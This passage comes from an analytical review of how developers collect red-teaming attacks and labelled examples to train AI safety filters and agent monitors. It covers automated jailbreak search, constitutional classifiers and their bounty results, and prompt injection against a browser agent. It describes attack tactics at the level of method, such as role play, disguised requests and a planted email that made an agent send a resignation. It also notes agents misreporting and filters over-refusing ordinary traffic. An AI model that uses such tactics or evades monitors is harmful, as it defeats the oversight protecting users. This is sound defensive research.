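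Two of the gaps they report are more serious. The models were trained on data that included Python code, but no participant asked for a malicious program. Anthropic staff also got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the released data. A map of the collected attacks can't show either gap. A tag for malicious code would have exposed the first, but only if someone had thought to include it.

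The success rates for each topic are rough because reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement reached at most 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models are also long out of date, so the particular gaps are mainly of historical interest. The concentration of attacks among a few workers probably still matters, since any project that pays per attack gives people the same reason to repeat themselves.

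### Giving writers assignments

Ganguli and colleagues suggested a future project could tell people which categories to attack. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did this at Google DeepMind with 225 writers, who produced 8,360 conversations. For each conversation, a program picked a safety rule to break, a level of aggression and a type of use, such as entertainment. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also picked a demographic group by race, gender or both. Writers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting.

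The assignments spread attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except those for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. The even spread also showed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-White women than its separate results for race and gender would predict. Without assignments, writers might have produced too few attacks on each combination of race and gender to show this.

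It is less clear that the assignments widened the collection as a whole. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's collection, a red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and ordinary use of a Google model in which the user had flagged a bad answer. They sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters. The effective numbers and percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

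| Source | Clusters with any conversations | Effective number of clusters | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 8.3 | Help with malicious acts (21%) |
| DEF CON | 20 | 10.3 | Refusals and AI training (18%) |
| STAR | 18 | 7.4 | Gender and race bias (25%) |
| Flagged by users | 20 | 7.3 | Advice and recommendations (30%) |

By this measure, STAR was slightly narrower than the two collections with more open instructions. STAR claims improved coverage in its abstract but only similar coverage in the caption to its map, and the counts fit the caption better. The researchers had deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes, so the narrower coverage isn't really a failure. Their assignments let them direct writers to particular areas, which is useful to a developer who already knows which area needs more examples.

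Nearly half of the conversations flagged by users fall into three clusters, on advice, on software and images, and on the model being unable to respond. Less than 1% of the conversations from the three red-teaming collections fall into those clusters, which is the most worrying part of the comparison. Many of the flagged answers may have been merely annoying, and STAR's writers couldn't upload files as ordinary users can. Still, Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the collections fully overlaps with the failures users reported.

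The comparison can't isolate the effect of the assignments, because the collections also differ in their writers and in the models they attacked. It also compares themes rather than tactics. Writers in STAR received instructions on whom to target and how aggressive to be, but a writer could have used the same tactic against every group.

The researchers also tested whether people are better at attacking a model about their own demographic group. They assigned half the attacks on each group to its members and found no significant difference in success. Group membership mattered more for labelling, where members judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations and other people in 41%. A cell that looks empty may therefore contain failures that the labellers didn't recognise.

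### Filling a grid by machine

STAR gave each writer at most five instructions because people can keep track of only so many. A program can work through a much larger set of combinations. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use *quality-diversity search*, which looks for the best solution in every cell of a grid instead of the single best solution overall. Their main grid has 10 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack, and each cell holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

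1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the category of harm and then for the style.
3. The program discards the rewrite if it is too similar to the original.
4. The target model answers the rewrite, and a judge model compares this answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

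On the marketplace, if a remark about windows got past the filter, it could be adapted into a question about a dog. Reusing successful attacks in this way works better than writing each one from scratch. When Samvelyan and colleagues applied the method to trivia questions, it filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% for a version without this reuse.

The grid's designers must already know the categories of harm and the styles of attack. They also wrote example rewrites by hand for every style. The search can find a prompt nobody had thought of within a cell, but it can't add a row or column. If Ganguli's team had used a grid without role play, they would have missed role-play attacks even after filling every cell.

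A full grid can also be less varied than it looks. The program assigns each rewrite to a cell before the rewrite exists, and nothing later checks that it fits. When the researchers removed the similarity filter from step 3, the share of prompts that succeeded rose from 92% to 99%, but many cells ended up with much the same prompt. A standard score for similarity within the set rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Each cell still had one prompt, so even the effective number of cells would have stayed at 100.

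The results also depend on the judge. In a version for cybersecurity, an automated test classed every prompt in the grid as a success against all four target models. Human experts agreed for 92% to 94% of the prompts against the two smaller models, but only 80% against the two larger ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the grids, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. After training, the share of those 300 prompts that succeeded fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the trained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

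The gap between 0.3% and 39% shows that a new search over the same 100 cells could still find many failures, even though the training set had 12 prompts for every cell. The 300 test prompts were attacks on the old model, while the new search could adapt to the trained one. A developer who tests only on leftover examples from the original collection will therefore overestimate the benefit of training.

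The training also gave some protection against another attack method, PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt. PAIR's success rate on a standard list of harmful requests fell from 14% to zero after training. That is encouraging, although 14% left little room for improvement. The experiment also didn't include training on 1,200 less varied prompts for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety.

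Later work has tried to fit more variety into each cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for keeping only one prompt per cell. Storing several prompts would help capture the different tricks that can share a cell, but the designers would still have to supply the rows and columns.

### Adding violations that rarely appear

A developer can also compare a taxonomy with an existing training set and write examples for the categories that have few. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) does this for a safety monitor that watches AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Before each action, the monitor decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it.

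Recorded agent runs contain few examples of some violations, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 write 512 new unsafe runs. Of these, 328 targeted mistakes the monitor had made on its training data, and 184 targeted categories with too few examples. GPT-5.6 also reviewed the results.

Each unsafe trajectory is paired with a harmless one that is identical until the violation, where one detail differs. For example, an agent might send a customer's file to an outside company in both versions but have permission in only one. The monitor can't tell the two apart by learning that outside companies are suspicious, because both versions mention one. The pairing also makes it harder for the monitor to learn only the style of the attacks, as Redwood's classifier may have done.

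Gu and colleagues describe each violation by the rule it breaks, the agent's mistake, the resulting harm and the source of the problem. With the new trajectories, the share of violations in which an agent misreported what had happened grew 7.9-fold, the share in which it mishandled an incident grew 3.2-fold, and the share that began with something in the agent's stored memory grew 2.7-fold.

These ratios are large partly because the categories were so rare at the start. Environmental harm and faulty governing rules remained almost absent, even though both were on the researchers' list. The researchers also counted each part of the description separately, so a category can look well covered when its examples all come from the same few situations. There are 9,600 possible combinations of the 12 kinds of broken rule, 10 mistakes, 10 harms and 8 sources, and 512 violations could cover at most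 about 5% of them, although many of the combinations make no sense.

The monitor did worse on every measure in the researchers' comparison when it was trained without the new trajectories, missing more violations and stopping more harmless runs. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of volume. The full training set had 3,184 trajectories, so the 512 pairs would make up about a third of it, and the researchers didn't replace them. Adding more examples of common violations, or harmless twins for the violations already in the data, might have helped just as much.

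The scores also combine all kinds of violation. If coverage were responsible for the improvement, one would expect the monitor to have improved most on the rare kinds, but the combined scores don't show whether it did.

### Varying size and variety separately

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the trade-off. They combined 2,949 harmful requests with a range of jailbreak templates and used the results to train four Llama and Qwen models. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe answer to the same prompt. They then tested the models on topics and attack styles left out of training.

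In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the number of training examples. More examples made all four models safer, and for three of them most of the gain came from the first 2,000. In another set, they varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve. Greater variety reduced successful attacks in some cases, but not significantly, and they concluded that the number of examples mattered more than their variety.

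This is the strongest evidence here against putting variety first. The researchers don't state in the main text whether they kept the training sets the same size when they added topics and styles. But if the sets grew, the extra examples should have made variety look more useful than it was, so the missing detail doesn't weaken the evidence.

The choice of test attacks is a bigger problem. ReNeLLM, a method that hides a request inside another task, supplied two of the training styles and one of the test styles. The training examples disguised requests as LaTeX or Python code, while the test examples used a teaching scenario. A model that learned to look for hidden requests in the training examples might also recognise them in the test examples. Variety in the training styles would then matter less in this test than against attackers who invent something unrelated.

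Some of the benefit of more examples may also come from a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 70B became the safest of the four models, but after nearly 4,000 examples it also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. All four models had already had safety training, so a few thousand examples may have made them quicker to refuse without teaching them much about the attacks. The other three models didn't become much more likely to refuse as examples were added, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the whole result.

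Two other experiments favour variety. *TRIDENT* (2025) compares three training sets built from the same harmful instructions. Two of the sets each disguise the instructions with a single jailbreak method, while the third uses many. Llama 3.1 8B was safest after training on the varied set. Differences in topic can't explain this result because the instructions were the same, which makes the experiment a better test of tactics than most. It doesn't test whether a larger set with one tactic could have made the model as safe.

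*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the harmful answers instead of the attacks. The researchers used three sampling methods to collect harmful answers from a model, then trained the model to avoid them. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time before training, compared with 36% after training on answers from independent sampling, 41% with a second method, and 24% with the researchers' own method, which aims for a more diverse set of answers.

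The researchers attribute the result to the wider coverage of failures. All three methods appear to have had the same budget of 64 responses, but a method that finds more harmful answers within that budget may also yield more training data, so volume and variety may again have changed together.

The experiments varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added topics and templates from a fixed collection, and a model that already refuses openly harmful requests may need only a few templates to learn to refuse disguised ones. The *TRIDENT* comparison changed the tactics while keeping the requests the same, and the 2026 experiment changed the model's answers. Adding a hundred examples to an empty cell will help only if the model hasn't already learned to handle that cell from other training. A developer can check this with little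 effort by testing the model on a few examples from the cell before collecting the rest.

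## Evidence from content filters and safeguards in use

Developers who run a filter on a live service can draw examples from their own traffic, which most of the researchers described so far could not do. Several have published how they choose examples for people to label and how well the resulting filter works. Nearly all the figures are the developers' own, and few come from comparisons that varied only the choice of examples.

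### Searching live traffic

OpenAI built a moderation filter in 2022 that scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately for the most severe forms of the first three. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, report that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so someone labelling prompts at random would have had to read about 2,500 to find one.

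OpenAI therefore used active learning. In each round, a program drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the latest filter. It then chose texts for labelling in three ways:

1. It took some at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary traffic.
2. It took some at random from those scoring above a threshold in at least one category, which were likely to be harmful.
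3. It took some with scores closest to 0.5, which is uncertainty sampling.

Finally, the program grouped the chosen texts by certain metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. If the marketplace had 10,000 messages about furniture and 100 about violins, furniture would get 10 times the weight of violins instead of 100 times.

To test the rule, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they trained the filter, scored 500,000 texts from live traffic, had people label about 2,000 texts chosen by the rule, and added these to the training set. They then repeated the procedure with randomly chosen texts. About 40% of the actively chosen texts contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

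| Category | Share of random texts | Share of chosen texts | Found in 2,000 random texts | Found in 2,000 chosen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 | 13 |

The filter also improved more with chosen texts than with random ones in every category. The researchers measured improvement by AUPRC, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a filter catches most harmful texts while raising few false alarms. They reported a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories.

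That figure is uncertain because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers picked the roughly 5,500 texts from live traffic that they used to test the filters. A random sample of that size would contain about five cases of self-harm and two of threatening hate, too few for a reliable measurement. If they used active learning to pick the texts, the test would favour the filter trained the same way. Still, a large advantage for active learning is easy to believe, because two examples of self-harm per round give a filter very little to learn from.

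### More positives without more kinds

The rule found harmful texts 10 to 22 times as often as random selection, but most of them probably resembled texts the filter could already detect. The second method selects only texts that the filter scores highly, and the third selects those whose classification is uncertain. Only the random method could select the remark about expensive windows, because its threat score was 0.06.

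Suppose the marketplace's 500,000 messages include 50 veiled threats of this kind, and the developer spends 500 of the 2,000 labels on messages chosen at random. Each veiled threat then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a labeller in each round, so the developer can expect to find one every 20 rounds. Meanwhile, every batch contains hundreds of open threats, so its share of harmful messages looks excellent.

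Markov and colleagues did not count kinds of failure beyond their eight categories, and they left out diversity sampling because it would have taken too much computing. But staff who attacked the filter by hand before release found other kinds of mistakes. The filter gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets, and it was liable to treat a statement of hatred for black cats as racism.

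The researchers addressed such mistakes with 69,000 examples, mostly built from templates that put the names of groups and of ordinary objects into the same negative sentences. These raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised it to 0.843. In another experiment, they added two machine-written examples with unchecked labels for every labelled example they already had, and the filter got worse.

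### Keeping some of the confident cases

A developer can assign a larger share of the labels to examples that the filter classifies confidently. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), the ShieldGemma Team describes how Google did this for a family of filters that check users' prompts to a language model and the model's responses. The team began with about 134,000 unlabelled examples. Language models had written 120,000 of them from lists of topics, harms and uses, and the rest came from a public Anthropic dataset.

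To reduce the number that people had to label, the team used *Cluster-Margin*, a method that combines uncertainty with diversity:

1. BERT turns every example into an embedding.
2. A clustering program groups examples with similar embeddings.
3. An earlier language model, Gemma 1, estimates the probability p that each example breaks a rule. The program keeps the examples with the smallest values of |p − 0.5|, along with 10% of the examples that have large values, in case the model is confidently wrong.
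4. The program takes examples from each cluster in turn until the batch is full.

The quantity in the third step is half the margin defined earlier, since there are only two possible labels. The fourth step stops one common subject from filling the batch. For example, the marketplace filter might give uncertain scores to 60 remarks on repair costs, 8 questions about pets and 4 messages in slang, when the labellers have time for only 20. Taking turns among the three groups selects 8, 8 and 4 messages, whereas a random draw from all 72 would select about 17, 2 and 1.

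This process cut the collection to 15,000 examples, and three people labelled each one. The team used 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing.

The 10% rule gives the remark about expensive windows a 1 in 10 chance of passing the third step, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the OpenAI example. If the remark then fell in a small cluster, it would probably reach a labeller, but it could easily be grouped with thousands of harmless messages about windows instead. A developer could also estimate how often the model is confidently wrong by labelling a separate random sample of the confident cases.

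It is hard to tell how much Cluster-Margin contributed to the result. The mid-sized ShieldGemma model had an average AUPRC 10.8% higher than Llama Guard 1's, a filter of similar size with about as much training data. But the two filters started from different language models and were trained on different examples. The 4,500 test examples also went through the same selection as the training examples, so the team's own test set probably contains too few of the cases that Gemma 1 got confidently wrong.

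### Sending disputed ads to experts

Google's advertising staff have tried using far fewer labels, all from experts. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method for finding ads that break a policy, such as a ban on clickbait. A language model first labels a large number of ads from a written description of the policy. A program clusters the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately, then finds where clusters of the two kinds overlap. Within each overlap, it picks pairs of ads that lie very close together but have different labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover more of the space.

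For example, the model might label "Lose weight with this one trick" as clickbait and "Lose weight with this simple plan" as benign. The ads are so similar that at least one label is worth rechecking.

The researchers randomly divide the experts' labels into two sets, fine-tune the model on one and test it on the other. They repeat the cycle until the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another, or until it stops improving. They measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

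$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of ads on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters each call 40% of the ads clickbait, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is about 0.79.

Krause and Chang tested the method on two models and two tasks. They compared it with training the same models on about 100,000 labels from online workers.

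| Model and task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did equally well with either set, even though one had far fewer labels. The larger model improved by 55% to 65% but remained far below the experts. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with Redwood's suspicion that a small classifier can't make much use of a few thousand difficult examples.

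The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which the post gives no data. In the published experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels, a roughly 220- to 400-fold reduction. The post rounds this up to three orders of magnitude.

Even the smaller ratio compares sets that differ in who labelled them and in their share of violations, as well as in size. Experts labelled one set and online workers the other, and the workers' labels matched the experts' only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. Since the test measured agreement with experts, a model that learned the workers' judgements perfectly would still have lost points. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads broke the policy, compared with 40% of those labelled by experts. The crowd-labelled set therefore contained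 about 5,000 violations and the expert-labelled set 100 to 180, so the crowd-labelled set had 28 to 50 times as many.

The third difference is the selection rule, and the experiment can't isolate its effect. Isolating it would require experts to label a few hundred ads chosen another way, with the same balance. The test ads also came from the disputed pairs, so the results don't show how either model would perform on ordinary ads.

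Like other rules that select examples by model uncertainty, this rule never sends the experts a veiled threat if the first model labels the threat and all its neighbours as benign.

### From a known violation to its neighbours

Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), another Google team, started from violations that people had already found. In *Enhancing User Safety*, they look for ads that become offensive next to a particular search. For example, an ad for a dress to wear on a night out is harmless on its own but offensive next to a search for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation.

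People labelled a small set of offensive ads. A program then linked ads with similar images or landing pages and spread the "offensive" label along the links. Ads that scored above a threshold joined the original set, and the program used the larger set to find borderline pairs of searches and ads. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to help train a large "teacher" model. The teacher labelled billions of examples, including millions of the borderline pairs, to train a small "student" model fast enough for live use.

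Diakonikolas and colleagues' theory makes this kind of search look unpromising. Ads are a more favourable case because advertisers reuse pictures and websites, which link ads with quite different wording. The marketplace developer might have similar links, for instance if several threats came from one account.

In a live A/B test against the old filter, the new filter reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without raising more false alarms. This is better evidence than most developers offer. But the old filter was a shallow model trained only on human labels, while the new one had a new design, a teacher and far more data, so the test doesn't show how much the search for neighbours contributed. The test also didn't involve the disputed-pair method.

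An automated rater, also built on Google's Gemini, judged the results. Kumar and colleagues report that when the rater and human experts disagreed on difficult cases, a panel sided with the rater more often than with the experts. They designed the rater differently from the teacher so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. Human labels on a sample of the live results would have been more convincing.

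Google has also tried updating a filter without retraining it. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) retrieve labelled examples and put them in a language model's prompt when it judges an ad. They report being able to enforce a rule against a new pattern of violation within days, although someone still has to notice the pattern first.

### Training from written rules

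Anthropic divided the work differently for filters against weapons-related requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people write rules and machines produce nearly all the training examples. Human attackers mainly test the finished filter.

The rules, called a constitution, list forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. Other programs translate and paraphrase them, and disguise them with known jailbreaks. The researchers then train one classifier to check what users write and another to check the model's answer as it appears. If a new danger emerges, they can add a rule and generate new data instead of recruiting more writers.

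They chose this approach partly because fine-tuning language models on successful human and automated attacks had disappointed them in early experiments. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They give no figures, and they fine-tuned the model being protected rather than a separate filter. The result still suggests that training on a collection of attacks may not fix other kinds of failures.

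The paper also reports that the classifiers caught more attacks as the training set grew. In a separate test, which seems to have kept the training set at a quarter of its full size, they generally caught more as the researchers increased the number of ways of disguising each example. Variety therefore appears to have helped even without more data. However, all the disguises came from the researchers' own list.

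To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Anthropic set ten questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of them the jailbreak got answered. It paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate, partly from the attackers' own accounts, that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

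None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was nearly as restrictive as Redwood's injury filter.

A later version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But this test used a fixed collection of attacks, and no paid attackers had tried to get past the new version. The researchers had also used their collection of jailbreaks to set the classifiers' thresholds, which may have inflated the result. The finding of thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak therefore applies to an earlier filter, not to the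 one that caused few extra refusals.

### What paid attackers can measure

The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), closes part of this gap by testing four systems with paid attackers and on ordinary traffic. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The first system is a version of the 2025 design. The second evaluates each answer together with the question. The third checks every exchange with a low-compute classifier and runs a better one only on suspicious exchanges, and the fourth uses the protected model's internal activations for the first check.

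| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages using internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

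Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack that got it to answer all eight questions. The system also takes far less compute to run than the others.

The rates fall steadily down the table, but the counts are small. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage one before it, 198,000 attempts would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be 48%. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations also treat the attempts as independent, but they aren't, because an attacker may send thousands of variations on one idea. So the table is weak evidence for ranking the last three systems.

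The campaigns also differed in ways that affect the counts. Unlike Redwood's contractors, the attackers were not randomly assigned to systems. Before testing the third and fourth systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the scoring guides, and changed the payments. Some of these changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

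A bigger limitation is that the results depend on who attacks the system. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. An estimate of the remaining failures based only on the paid attackers would have missed that failure.

Payment also influenced which failures attackers reported. In the 2025 programme, most of the best-scoring reports exploited the scoring guide, either by making the questions more innocent or by drawing out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Redwood's instructions to its contractors had a similar effect. Anthropic later raised the maximum payment to $35,000, reduced payments for attacks that got few questions answered and added a bonus for each especially detailed answer. The new scheme resembles dmz's proposal to pay writers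 for the worst failures, though Anthropic didn't test how much it changed the attacks.

Attacks mostly led to changes in the design of these filters rather than in their training data. Further testing of the 2025 system uncovered answers that looked harmless alone but not beside the question, so the researchers began judging the two together. This required no new training examples, because their existing question classifier worked well on whole exchanges. For some failures, more context may therefore improve a filter more than additional examples would. The marketplace filter, for example, might recognise the question about the dog if it could see that the sender had just demanded a refund.

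The division of labour isn't absolute. Cunningham and colleagues tested the fourth system's components on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from attackers whose work had never entered the training data, which implies that other attackers' work had. Splitting the data by attacker is a stricter test than splitting it at random, because one person's attacks tend to share the same tricks. The test is still easier for the filter than facing a new attacker who can adapt to it.

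### Retraining agents on new attacks

Users can attack an AI agent directly, and others can attack it through the material it reads. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. In a December 2025 post on its Atlas browser agent, OpenAI says it released a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it after its automated testing found a new class of these attacks.

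OpenAI trained the attacking program by reinforcement learning, so it learned from its successes and failures. According to a passage quoted by ITPro, the company keeps training new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that the current agent fails to resist. This resembles Yun and colleagues' retraining loop. But Kaushik's randomised trial suggests that the training data should also include some failed attacks. The data also needs harmless emails with ordinary requests, or the agent may learn to ignore every instruction it reads.

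Agents are well suited to automated attack because a program can often check whether the attack succeeded. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. A program can detect the resignation email without a person judging its meaning. Subtler failures, such as an agent recommending a product because of instructions on a web page, would still need a human labeller.

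OpenAI found the attacks behind this update through its own search, so it could retrain the agent without waiting for users to be harmed. To learn whether retraining made the agent harder to fool, OpenAI would have to run a new search against the updated version, as Samvelyan and colleagues did with their own retrained model. OpenAI expects to keep finding attacks and has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.
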